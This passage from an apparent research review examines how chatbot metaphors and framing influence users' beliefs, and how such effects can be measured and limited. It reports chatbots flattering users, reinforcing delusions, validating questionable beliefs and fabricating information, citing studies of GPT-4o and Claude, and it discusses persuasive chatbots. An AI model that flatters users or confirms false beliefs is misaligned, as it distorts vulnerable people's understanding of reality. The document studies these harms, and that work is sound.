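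The cases also do not show how common the problem is. Brooks campaigns with the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, and Roine and colleagues acknowledge that he probably selected which conversations to share. The same organisation supplied some of the logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed, so the two sources are not fully independent. Thousands of people may have had similar conversations, lost interest after an hour and never published the transcripts.

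Close reading is good for showing how a chatbot uses a plot to answer a user's doubt, but it cannot show why the model produced that plot. Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots learned to use masterplots because their developers trained them to maximise engagement, though they did not examine how any chatbot was trained. They also make the broader claim that these mechanisms occur in all conversations with chatbots, which would have to be tested on a sample of ordinary conversations.

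Real users may already have been vulnerable before they talked to a chatbot, and tests with simulated users avoid this problem. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user in 20-turn conversations that began with topics such as conspiracies, mania and pseudoscience. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, including flattery and reinforcement of delusions. The simulated user had the same instructions each time, so the difference must come largely from the models. GPT-5 still rarely pushed back. Both models are now old, and the test measures only the chatbot's behaviour, since a simulated user cannot be harmed.

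### How often it happens in real conversations

The best estimate of frequency comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for signs of disempowerment, which it defines as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that are not truly one's own, or acting against one's values.

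A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would lead the user to a false belief.

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Is sycophantic or lets a minor factual error pass |
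| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or provides fabricated information |

The severe level occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In about 1 in 2,100 (0.048%), the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as telling Claude "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

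In conversations with moderate or severe distortion, the most common cause was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. As in the feedback loop, users typically sought confirmation and built on it, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. The most common subject was other people's thoughts or feelings, and the user who resigned was also guessing at the team's.

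Users often liked these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, which suggests that many of these users had not noticed anything wrong.

The ratings probably miss many one-sided stories about ordinary life. Claude Opus 4.5 could read the transcript but could not ask the user's colleagues what happened. It could recognise an imaginary surveillance plot more easily than an unfair account of a resignation, because the claim that a team resented someone is plausible even if it is false.

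The severe rate is also less precise than it looks. In a validation test, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but a moderate case rated as severe would still meet that standard. Because severe cases are so rare, even a low error rate can considerably change their estimated rate. The figures cover one company's users during one week, and other models may behave differently.

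Lasting effects are even harder to judge from the logs, because the researchers examined each conversation separately and could not follow users from one to the next. A user who seemed convinced may have dropped the idea the next day after talking to a friend, and others may have acted on a belief months later without showing any sign of it in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues say their count of adopted beliefs is probably a minimum, since many users never report back, but it could also include people whose enthusiasm lasted only an evening.

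## How can a framing effect on users be measured?

Conversation logs can show that a user came to believe a model's story, but not what the user would have believed without it. To estimate the effect of a metaphor or story, researchers have to assign people at random to replies with and without it. They must first decide what the comparison reply will contain, how many metaphors to test, how much of the conversation to control, and what to ask people afterwards.

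### Building the literal control

A literal control should differ from the reply being tested only in its frame, but changing the frame tends to change the facts, warmth and length too. "You got off a sinking ship" suggests that the team was failing, and it also sounds more sympathetic than "You resigned." If readers of the first reply blame the employer more, either difference could be the reason.

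Researchers can easily match the length of the two replies by counting words. To match their warmth, they can put the same sympathetic sentence in both, have people outside the experiment rate how warm each reply sounds, and revise the replies until the ratings are similar. They should also check how severe and how ordinary each version sounds, since the two sides in the crime studies disagreed about this.

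Facts are harder to match, because metaphors themselves suggest facts. A plain restatement ("You stopped answering your team, then resigned") contains only what the user said, so comparing it with the metaphor measures everything the metaphor added. A literal paraphrase ("Your team was failing, and you left") also suggests that the team was failing, so comparing it with the metaphor measures only what the image adds. If the ship metaphor and the paraphrase shift blame equally, the shift probably comes from the suggestion that the team was failing. The restatement is the better control for measuring unintended influence, because the model had no evidence that the team was failing.

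The control only has to avoid metaphors that interpret the user's experience, because a control with no metaphors at all is unrealistic. *Metaphor in usage* (Steen, Dorst and colleagues, 2010) found that 7.7% of the words in a sample of everyday British conversation were related to metaphor. At that rate, a 50-word reply would contain about four such words. Most are as unremarkable as "saw" in "you saw that you had to go".

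### One metaphor or many

An experiment with one metaphor can only support a conclusion about that metaphor. Suppose metaphors for a resignation shift blame by 0.2 standard deviations (SDs) on average, and the effects of individual metaphors have an SD of 0.1. A researcher who picks one at random could get one with an effect of zero or of 0.4. Recruiting more people would measure that metaphor's effect more precisely but would not provide any more information about the others. Testing 20 metaphors would reduce the uncertainty in the average effect due to the choice of metaphor to 0.1/√20, or about 0.02.

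For the results to apply to ordinary replies, the metaphors should come from such replies. Researchers could send the same message to several current models many times, collect the metaphors in the replies, and test a sample of them. If researchers wrote the metaphors themselves, they would probably choose striking ones and overestimate the effect. Users' messages should be representative too, so a full research programme would include messages about illnesses and quarrels as well as resignations.

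### Fixed text or live conversation

When a study uses a fixed text, everyone in a group reads the same words, so the cause of any difference between groups is easier to identify. But participants usually have to imagine the experience, and they cannot reply. In a live conversation they can discuss something that happened to them, but researchers have less control over what they read. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that personalisation adds variation that a fixed script does not have. Users also influence what the model writes next, so after several turns the groups may be discussing different things.

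A model may not always follow instructions to use or avoid metaphors. If 90% of replies in the metaphor group contain a metaphor but so do 20% in the literal group, the rates differ by only 70 percentage points, and a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations shows up as 0.14. Detecting it would then take about 800 people per group instead of 392. Excluding the conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions would not solve this, because it may use more metaphors with people who write vividly, so the two groups could end up with different kinds of people.

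One compromise is to script the first reply for each group, then let the conversation continue live with the same instructions to the model in every group. Any average difference that develops later then results from the first reply.

### Judgements of cause and blame, and intended action

Participants can divide 100 points of responsibility for the two weeks of silence among themselves, the team, the employer and circumstances. A separate question should cover the cause, since someone can believe that exhaustion caused the silence and still feel responsible for it. An open question such as "Why did this happen?" should come first, because asking about blame may prompt participants to think of it.

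A null result can be hard to interpret when a study asks too few questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked two questions about science funding, and the answers barely changed. They could not tell whether their system had little effect or had changed an opinion they had not asked about, so they asked more questions in the next experiment. They also used quantile regression to estimate the effect separately at low, middle and high points of the scale, as well as on average. Their system mainly raised the lowest closeness scores, meaning that fewer people felt the issue had very little to do with their lives.

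Researchers can measure intended action by asking participants to rate how likely they are to contact their former colleagues. Stating an intention takes little effort, so researchers learn more by asking people to write the message, as Cheng and colleagues did, or by asking two weeks later whether they sent one.

None of these measures shows whether a judgement became more accurate. To test accuracy for a real event, researchers need an independent account of it, perhaps from one of the user's colleagues. They can also invent an event, decide in advance what happened, and give participants only part of the information.

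### Scales for absorption, identity and ownership

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured narrative transportation with four questions from a short version of the usual questionnaire. The questions covered how much readers pictured themselves in the scenario, were mentally involved in it, wanted to learn more and were affected emotionally. The scale suits a retelling of several paragraphs better than a single metaphor. A high score does not show that the reader accepted the story's conclusion.

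The narrative identity questionnaire that Kommers and colleagues used does not record which story people tell, so a user who replaced a story of failure with one of escape could get the same score before and after. *AI-Mediated Self* asks whether users are working towards a future they have chosen or one "the system has made convincing". To study that, researchers would need to read users' stories and ask how they arrived at them.

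The authenticity ratings that Yang and colleagues used would also suit a chatbot's reply, but their ownership rating would not, because users don't think of the reply as their own writing. It would be more useful to ask users whether they agree with a statement such as "This is how I would describe what happened." Agreement would still be ambiguous, because the reply may have matched what the user already thought, or the user may have adopted its description.

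Users' sense of control also doesn't show that they were free of the assistant's influence. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants whether they or the writing assistant had controlled the story, and the answers had almost no correlation with participants' policy attitudes (r = 0.04).

Questionnaires about feelings can omit the feeling a reply produces. Yang and colleagues used a short scale whose five positive words were "active", "determined", "attentive", "inspired" and "alert". Participants who felt calm or relieved after reading a comforting metaphor could not have reported it on this scale, which may be one reason positive feelings hardly changed in that study.

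### Word counts, uptake and awareness

Word-count tools sort the words of a text into categories such as negative emotion, while sentiment tools score its overall tone. Both work well for comparing style. Using 109 such features, Ashkinaze and colleagues trained software to distinguish people's own sentences from the AI suggestions they had accepted. Given one text of each kind, it would correctly tell which was which more than 91% of the time. But these tools can miss the meaning that matters most here, such as the difference in blame between "I failed the team" and "The team failed me", which use nearly the same words.

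To measure uptake, researchers can ask participants to retell the story, as if to a friend, after the model's reply is hidden. Coders who do not know which reply each person read can then look for the model's image, other images from the same source, and the model's conclusion in plain words ("the place was failing anyway"). The last category matters because people can accept an interpretation but forget the phrase. Repeating the phrase also does not prove that they believe it.

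Measuring whether users adopt a model's metaphor requires a control group, because many tired people would say "out of fuel" without a model suggesting it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that words associated with AI had become moderately more common in unscripted speech, but many of them were already on the rise before 2022. To show that AI caused the change, researchers would have to follow individual speakers and record how much AI text they encountered.

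Uptake also depends on how much there is to borrow. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) studied people practising a second language with an AI or a human partner. The AI introduced 79.6 new words on average, and learners adopted 9.3% of them. Human partners introduced 36.4, and learners adopted 16.2%. After the researchers adjusted for the number of words on offer and how much the learner spoke, the difference between partners was not statistically significant. Similarly, a chatbot that uses ten metaphors in a conversation gives the user more opportunities to repeat one than a chatbot that uses a single metaphor.

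Researchers should ask about awareness last, because these questions reveal what the study is about. They can start with "What affected your answers?", then ask "Did the reply compare the experience to anything?" and "Did that comparison change how you saw it?" This separates noticing a metaphor from acknowledging its influence. Someone who denies being influenced may be right, because an average effect can leave many people unaffected.

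### How trained coders identify metaphors

Researchers need a consistent way to find metaphors, both in the replies and in what users write afterwards. Many linguists use MIPVU, which Steen and colleagues developed at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam from an earlier procedure called MIP. (Gerard Steen later led the failed replication of the crime study.) In simplified form, a coder does the following:

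1. Read the whole text.
2. Divide it into lexical units, most of which are single words.
3. Work out what each unit means in this context.
4. Check in a dictionary whether it has a more basic current meaning, usually a more concrete or physical one.
5. Mark the unit as metaphorical if the two meanings are distinct but comparing them makes sense of the contextual one.

In "you saw that you had to go", "saw" means "realised", but its more basic meaning is to perceive with the eyes. Realising something resembles seeing it, so the coder marks "saw" as metaphorical. MIPVU adds rules for similes and a label for doubtful cases called "When in doubt, leave it in".

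In tests by Steen and colleagues, four coders working independently all agreed on about 92% of words. But raw agreement can be misleading. In *What the MIPVU protocol doesn't tell you (even though it mostly does)*, Nacey, Krennmayr and colleagues (2019) point out that a coder who labeled every word "not metaphor" would agree with an expert on about 92% of words in ordinary conversation, because that many are literal.

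Researchers therefore report kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Steen and colleagues achieved about 0.85. In *Child-Directed Speech Is Semantically Constrained*, two research assistants agreed on 95% of words in adults' speech to children, but their kappa was only 0.33, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 93% agreement. Their kappa for speech between adults was 0.60.

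Even experienced coders can misapply the procedure. When Nacey and colleagues asked three metaphor researchers to divide two newspaper articles into lexical units, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.29), mostly because they misunderstood or overlooked parts of the guidelines.

Coders using MIPVU mark metaphorical words but do not identify the comparison behind them. They would mark "sinking" and "ship" separately without recording that the ship stands for a team or that its crew should leave. They have to add the source, target and entailments in a second stage. *Metaphorical language and psychopathological symptoms*, a case study of trauma victims' metaphors, reports a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.70 for groups of sources and 0.87 for the kind of target.

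Searching for metaphors from a prepared list would be quicker, but *Metaphor analysis meets lexical strings* notes that such lists are vulnerable to confirmation bias. A researcher who looks only for ship and fuel metaphors will miss a model's habit of calling resignations "closed chapters".

### How well language models identify metaphors

Language models can help identify metaphors in text. Studies usually report an F1 score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of marked words that are metaphors with the share of metaphors that the model found. *Metaphor Identification Using Large Language Models* (Fuoli, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on complete film reviews. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann, 2026) used several standard collections of text, and *Discovering Conceptual Metaphors Across Topics and Media Types* (Leto, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested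 a small open model, Qwen3-8B.

| Study and text | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuoli and colleagues, film reviews | Instructions only | 0.73 |
| | Worked examples with explanations | 0.76 |
| | Further training on coded reviews | 0.79 |
| Otmakhova and colleagues, running text | Gemini 2.5, instructions only | 0.34 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.0, instructions only | 0.33 |
| | Small model trained for the task | 0.78 |
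| Leto and colleagues, standard test | Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 0.82 |
| Leto and colleagues, newly labelled tweets | Qwen3-8B, instructions only | 0.64 |

The scores cannot be compared directly because the studies defined metaphors differently and scored different units. The low scores on running text came from models marking too many literal words as metaphors. The drop for Qwen3-8B suggests that a good score on a well-known test may not carry over to new material. Current models may do better than those in the table, but none of the scores comes from tests on chatbot replies about users' lives.

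Naming a metaphor's source is harder. Given 99 categories, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 each chose the correct one 53% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier trained by Otmakhova and colleagues. Even the correct category may be too broad. The researchers point out that immigrants who "flood" a country and "waves" of immigrants both draw on water, but only "flood" suggests the need for a barrier. Likewise, "You got off a sinking ship" and "You jumped ship" share a source, but the second suggests disloyalty.

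Leto and colleagues come closer to measuring what a metaphor implies. They had the model state the problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy that each metaphor suggests, which are Entman's four functions of a frame. Annotators rated the model's interpretations, including some category labels, between 3.76 and 4.23 out of 5 on average. But the method only examines verb-noun pairs, so it would miss "You were an engine out of fuel".

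*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found too little agreement to rely on either people's or models' labels for training software. It recommends checking a model against trained annotators on every new task, and asking annotators to mark the expression that prompted each label. In a framing trial, two people could code the same 200 replies, then use a model for the rest only if its labels matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched each other's.

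### A worked trial on the resignation message

Suppose researchers want to know whether a metaphor changes how much responsibility people accept for the two weeks of silence, and whether offering several metaphors reduces the effect. They collect 20 metaphors from models' ordinary replies to "I stopped answering my team for two weeks, then resigned." Participants imagine that they sent this message and, at random, receive one of three kinds of reply. These are the versions for the ship:

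| Arm | Reply |
|---|---|
| Metaphor | That sounds hard. You got off a sinking ship. You can tell me as much or as little about it as you like. You stopped answering your team for two weeks, and then you resigned. |
| Literal control | That sounds hard. You have now left your job. You can tell me as much or as little about it as you like. You stopped answering your team for two weeks, and then you resigned. |
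| Several metaphors as options | That sounds hard. This could be like getting off a sinking ship, running out of fuel, or leaving a party without saying goodbye. You stopped answering your team for two weeks, and then you resigned. |

All three replies have 35 words and restate the same facts. The metaphor comes early because the crime studies found no effect when it came last. Each person in the metaphor arm sees one of the 20 images, and each person in the options arm sees one of the 20 along with two others that have different implications.

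The rest of the session would run in this order:

1. Participants explain in their own words why the silence happened.
2. They divide 100 points of responsibility for it. The share they give themselves is the main outcome, which the researchers name in advance.
3. They rate how likely they would be to contact their colleagues.
4. After an unrelated task, they retell the events as if to a friend.
5. They answer the questions about awareness.
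6. Two weeks later, they retell the events and divide the points again.

If people in the metaphor arm accept less responsibility than those in the literal arm, the metaphors have affected their judgement. If those in the options arm fall in between, offering alternatives may have helped. But the options and metaphor replies differ in more than the number of images. The options reply also says "could be" and, to keep the length equal, leaves out the invitation to say more. Adding arms that change one of these things at a time would show which mattered. If uptake rises but responsibility does not change, the images were probably memorable but not persuasive.

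### How many people the trial needs

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. When researchers express scores in SDs, the difference between two groups of n people has a standard error of √(2/n). To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of trials (80% power), the true difference, d, has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Rearranging gives:

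n per arm = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/d²

| Difference to detect between two arms | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SDs | 392 |
| 0.36 SDs | 121 |
| Uptake of 30% against 10% | 62 |

The last row uses a similar formula for percentages. Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23 SDs, which agrees with the first formula. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people, so a study with 30 people per group has little chance of finding effects as small as those in most metaphor research.

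These figures assume a single comparison, but three arms make three pairs. If the replies had no effect, testing every pair at 5% would produce at least one false positive in about 12% of trials. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. This trial has two planned comparisons, metaphor arm against each of the other arms, so each must meet a threshold of 2.5%. The 1.96 in the formula becomes 2.24, and the sample needed to detect a difference of 0.2 SDs rises from 392 to about 475 per arm.

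Additional outcomes multiply the number of tests again. For these outcomes, researchers often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among significant results. This is less strict than a Bonferroni correction, so it suits secondary outcomes better. Ashkinaze and colleagues controlled the rate across 12 comparisons in each experiment.

Variation between metaphors also increases the sample size needed. If their effects have an SD of 0.1, as in the earlier example, a study using 20 metaphors needs about 540 participants per arm instead of 475. Allowing for a fifth of participants to drop out before the follow-up, it needs to recruit 675 per arm, or about 2,000 people in total.

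### Demand effects and missing controls

Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answers they think the researchers want, which is called a demand effect. To control for this, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared the As-If Machine with an expert-written story on the same issue, whose readers could guess the topic just as easily. In the resignation trial, researchers could describe the study as one about how people respond to chatbots, include questions about clarity and helpfulness, and ask participants at the end what they thought it was testing. Because a metaphor is more noticeable than a plain sentence, participants who read one may still be more likely to guess the study's purpose.

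A study that measures people before and after a reply still needs a control group. Suppose distress falls from 6.0 to 5.0 on a ten-point scale after a metaphor, and from 6.0 to 5.2 after a literal reply. The metaphor's effect is 0.2 points, but a study without the literal group would have reported a full point. The study of The House with a Million Windows has this weakness.

An earlier measurement is still useful alongside a control group. If people's answers before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer reduces the number of participants needed per arm from 392 to about 200. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to change it, so researchers can ask a related question beforehand instead, such as how much responsibility employees generally have for telling colleagues that they are struggling.

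### Delayed follow-up and conversation logs

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the task and recommend following people over time. A metaphor's effect might fade within an hour, or it might grow as someone repeats the phrase to friends. But in a follow-up study, the first questionnaire can fix an answer in people's memories, so some participants should answer only the later one. If more people drop out of one group than another, the remaining participants in each group may no longer be comparable.

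Researchers can avoid the artificial setting of an experiment by using logs of real conversations to measure how often models use metaphors without being asked and whether users repeat them later in the chat. But a model's metaphors depend on what the user has written. A user whose team is compared to a sinking ship had probably already described it as failing, so it is hard to tell whether the metaphor changed their view. A company could address this by instructing its model to avoid figurative descriptions in a random half of conversations and comparing what users write afterwards. It would still not learn what users told their friends or whether they contacted their colleagues, and it would be experimenting on people who had come for help.

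### Testing frames on distressed people

The users a metaphor might affect most, such as those who are ashamed or exhausted, are also the ones an experiment could most easily harm. Researchers can start with imagined events and move to real but mild ones. Participants in the study by Yang and colleagues wrote about real stress, but none reported a current mental health diagnosis or treatment. The researchers told them to leave out highly sensitive details such as full names and specific medical diagnoses. Ashkinaze and colleagues warned people about the serious medical content of their first experiment in both the recruitment notice and the consent form.

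Consent is difficult because a full explanation would reveal what the trial is testing. Researchers can tell participants beforehand that the replies differ in wording and may affect how they see the event, and withhold only the details until the end. They can then show everyone all three replies and explain that the model had no information beyond one sentence. This may not undo the effect, since telling people that a writing assistant was biased, after they had used it, did not reverse the change in their opinions. Researchers should therefore not test an interpretation that would do harm if a participant kept believing it, such as the idea that a patient is dying because they did not fight hard enough.

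Excluding everyone in distress would make the trial safer, but its results might not apply to the people who most need protection. A later trial could include them with a clinician available, use only interpretations that a therapist would consider reasonable, and stop early if participants in one arm began to do worse.

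## What can developers and designers do?

Developers can train a model on principles that change how it describes users' lives, and designers can change what an app lets users do with a reply. In their published principles, OpenAI and Anthropic ask models to respect users' judgement, but these principles apply only indirectly to metaphors users didn't request. The evidence for more specific measures is uneven, and some plausible ones have had little effect in experiments.

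### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

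None of the five values is specifically about metaphor or storytelling, but OpenAI comes close to addressing the interpretation of users' lives when it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). The model may point out consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as the user's decision. OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email.

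By the same reasoning, a model should not tell the user who resigned, "Deep down you knew." But the email is an easier case, because the user has not sent it and can still change their mind. The other user has already resigned, so the model can only influence what they think the resignation meant. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

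The company also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that the retired guidance included requests to love humanity and be curious, which are more than stylistic preferences. Figurative language is just as hard to classify. A reviewer who treats "sinking ship" as style will check whether it sounds natural, while one who treats it as content will ask what evidence there is that the team was failing.

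### Anthropic's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses to train Claude, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking "over reliance on Claude" and respect users' right to reach their own conclusions. They describe flattery as corrosive and reject "empty validation". They also ask for neutral terms rather than loaded ones on political topics. Loaded terms can settle personal questions too, for example when a model chooses "escaped" over "abandoned".

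Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not express more certainty than it has. This rule applies to the sinking ship metaphor in the resignation example, because the user's two events are not enough to be certain of anything about the team. It fits better than their rule against "deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature", because they define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs, and nobody in the example was attempting that.

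The sections on helpfulness and honesty in Claude's constitution (Askell et al.) contain no specific guidance on metaphor or on retelling a user's experience. In the closest example, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but it could say that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the person's grief reflects how much they cared. The constitution describes this as avoiding deception while choosing what to emphasise and how to frame it compassionately.

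They therefore accept that a kind reply frames the experience. The remark about hindsight is true of almost any such death, but the one about grief interprets the person's feelings. It is also hard to reject, because someone who mostly feels guilty would have to deny that they cared. It is probably kind, but it meets few of the criteria for a reply that doesn't impose an interpretation.

For requests for dangerous information, Askell and colleagues suggest imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because the model's way of answering is in effect a policy. The same exercise is useful for metaphors that users didn't ask for. Among 1,000 people who stopped answering their team for two weeks and then resigned, some left a failing employer and others let good colleagues down. "You got off a sinking ship" fits only the first group, whereas a question about those two weeks fits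 both.

Publishing principles also does not guarantee that models will follow them. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec (*OpenAI重构AI模型指南*, 2026). Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

### Asking for an image or offering several

A model could ask, "What was it like?" before comparing the resignation to anything. Interviewers who use Clean Language have brought out people's own metaphors with similar questions. But in their studies of AI retellings, Yang, Kommers and their colleagues did not test whether asking first makes the model's own interpretation less influential.

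The question also carries a risk, because a user who feels ashamed may answer, "I was a rat leaving a ship." The experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that people can come to believe what they helped write, so choosing this image might strengthen the shame. A model that then elaborated on the rat would make the shame worse, even though the image came from the user.

Offering several readings is better supported by evidence. Seeing both crime metaphors helped people recognise what each implied, but the experiment did not show that this protected them from being influenced by either.

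A designer would also need to make sure the readings differ. Because models tend to reuse the same images, a request for three metaphors might produce three ways of saying that the user needed rest. The instructions could ask for readings that disagree about who was responsible.

### Labelling AI text and naming the source of a reading

Labeling an interpretation as AI-written is the simplest way to tell users where it comes from, but experiments give little reason to expect this to help much. After reviewing earlier work, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Train Yourself as an LLM* that such labels do not reliably reduce a message's influence. They cite an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues (2025), *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues on imagined conflicts suggest the same. Chatbot users also already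 know that they are reading AI text, so a label would tell them nothing new.

A more useful note would separate what the user said from what the model added, for example, "You told me about the two weeks. I'm guessing that the team was failing." This gives the user something specific to correct. Experiments on labels don't test this kind of note, because a label identifies who wrote the text, not which parts are guesses. The note could backfire by making the model seem more careful and therefore more trustworthy.

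Memory makes it harder for users to see where an interpretation came from. Mowshowitz summarises the new Model Spec's advice on using earlier conversations and saved memories to understand what users want as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising, and working the information in silently or naturally where possible. This spares users many awkward reminders. But if the system has saved a guess that the user's team resented them, using it silently gives the user no chance to correct it. An app could display the saved guess when it affects an interpretation and show whether it came from the user or the model.

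### Leaving out feelings and letting users edit

A model can also avoid asserting what the user feels. The As-If Machine had this restriction, but the experiments did not test whether it changed the system's influence. When someone describes a bad month, a chatbot can hardly ignore their feelings, but it can respond to the ones they have mentioned and ask about any others.

Developers could let users edit or reject a retelling as a safeguard, although the study by Yang and colleagues did not measure what editing changed. Being able to reject text may offer limited protection, since the amount of AI text that users of the As-If Machine accepted was unrelated to their attitudes afterwards.

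People have to notice an interpretation before they can reject it, so an edit button should help more with an invented event, such as a phone call that never happened, than with a flattering plot. The app also has to apply the correction to its memory. Otherwise, a user could delete a sinking ship metaphor from a retelling and still get advice based on it a month later.

### LLMimic

Developers and designers can also prepare users for a model's influence. Fan and colleagues built LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and pick the answer that a reward model would score highest, while their own score changes with each choice. The tutorial includes examples of stereotypes and manipulation, and participants also produce persuasive messages about losing weight.

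The researchers randomly assigned people in the United States to LLMimic or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 of them. Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, one tried to get money for no specific cause, and one recommended hotels and gave some priority as "Featured". The payments were simulated.

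The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after LLMimic than after the video (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). The percentage of people persuaded would fall by less than 42%. For example, 32.4% of the video group agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause, and an odds ratio of 0.58 would reduce this to about 22%. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the interval also includes effects close to zero.

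It is unclear why the tutorial worked. Participants rated their knowledge of AI higher after it, but this did not explain the difference in persuasion. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups. LLMimic was also interactive and taught people about persuasion, so a short lesson on persuasion might have worked just as well without the role-play.

All three chatbots, including the one collecting for charity, persuaded a smaller share of LLMimic users than of video viewers. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that general resistance is a limitation, because AI persuasion can also do good. They see signs of better judgement in the amounts people agreed to pay. Among those who paid, LLMimic users gave more to the charity than video viewers did (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these averages leave out everyone who refused,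 and with 274 people divided among six groups, probably only about a dozen video viewers paid the chatbot without a cause.

All three chatbots were designed to persuade, so the study is indirect evidence about unintended metaphors. The hotel chatbot is the closest comparison because it worked partly through how it presented the options. The user who resigned has no purchase to refuse and may see no reason to be on guard. Fan and colleagues tested people right after the tutorial, and someone lying awake months later may not remember it.

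### Checking updates for new verbal habits

OpenAI added words such as "goblin" to its check for verbal tics because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked it to, not because a test score had dropped. The investigation led to new tools for auditing model behaviour. Counting a word works well when somebody already suspects it, but people are less likely to suspect comforting images such as journeys.

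Developers would have to repeat the search often. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The company gave this number in an account of its testing process, which it published after an update made the model too flattering (cited in Willison, 2025).

For a broader check, developers could send the same 2,000 personal messages to the old and new models and compare how often each metaphor appears in the replies. Suppose journey metaphors appear in 8% of the old model's replies and 12% of the new one's. If the two sets of replies are independent, the difference of 4 percentage points has a standard error of just under 1 point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

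A rise in journey metaphors may be harmless, so reviewers should also record whom each reply holds responsible and what it suggests doing next. If the new model more often blames employers whom users haven't mentioned, that is a better reason to delay the update. OpenAI's investigation measured how often words appeared but not how they affected users, which would take a randomised trial.

### The costs of caution

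A tentative reply may comfort people less than a firm one, though how much less is unknown. Askell and colleagues criticise "hedge-everything" help and regard deliberately vague answers as a form of dishonesty when they are meant to placate someone. Developers may also have trouble judging this loss of comfort from user ratings. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the affirming replies, so a more careful model could get lower ratings even if it served users better.

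Several interpretations also take more effort to consider than one. Someone who has barely slept may not want to choose among three metaphors or invent a fourth. A model could begin with brief sympathy and one easy question, then offer alternatives once the user wants to work out what happened. This seems sensible, but it would need testing with distressed users, whom most trials exclude.

Banning metaphor would be a mistake. Comparing an atom to the solar system helps students understand something they cannot see, and a patient who calls herself a fighter may want the model to use her word. A ban would also be hard to enforce because ordinary language is full of metaphors.

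Strict rules can also have side effects in training. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The goblins show that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which training rewarded it, so a model trained never to interpret a user's experience might become evasive in general.

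A narrower rule would cover only metaphors and stories that add a cause, motive or judgement the user's account does not support. Developers would still have to check that the model describes a partner's repeated threats as abuse.
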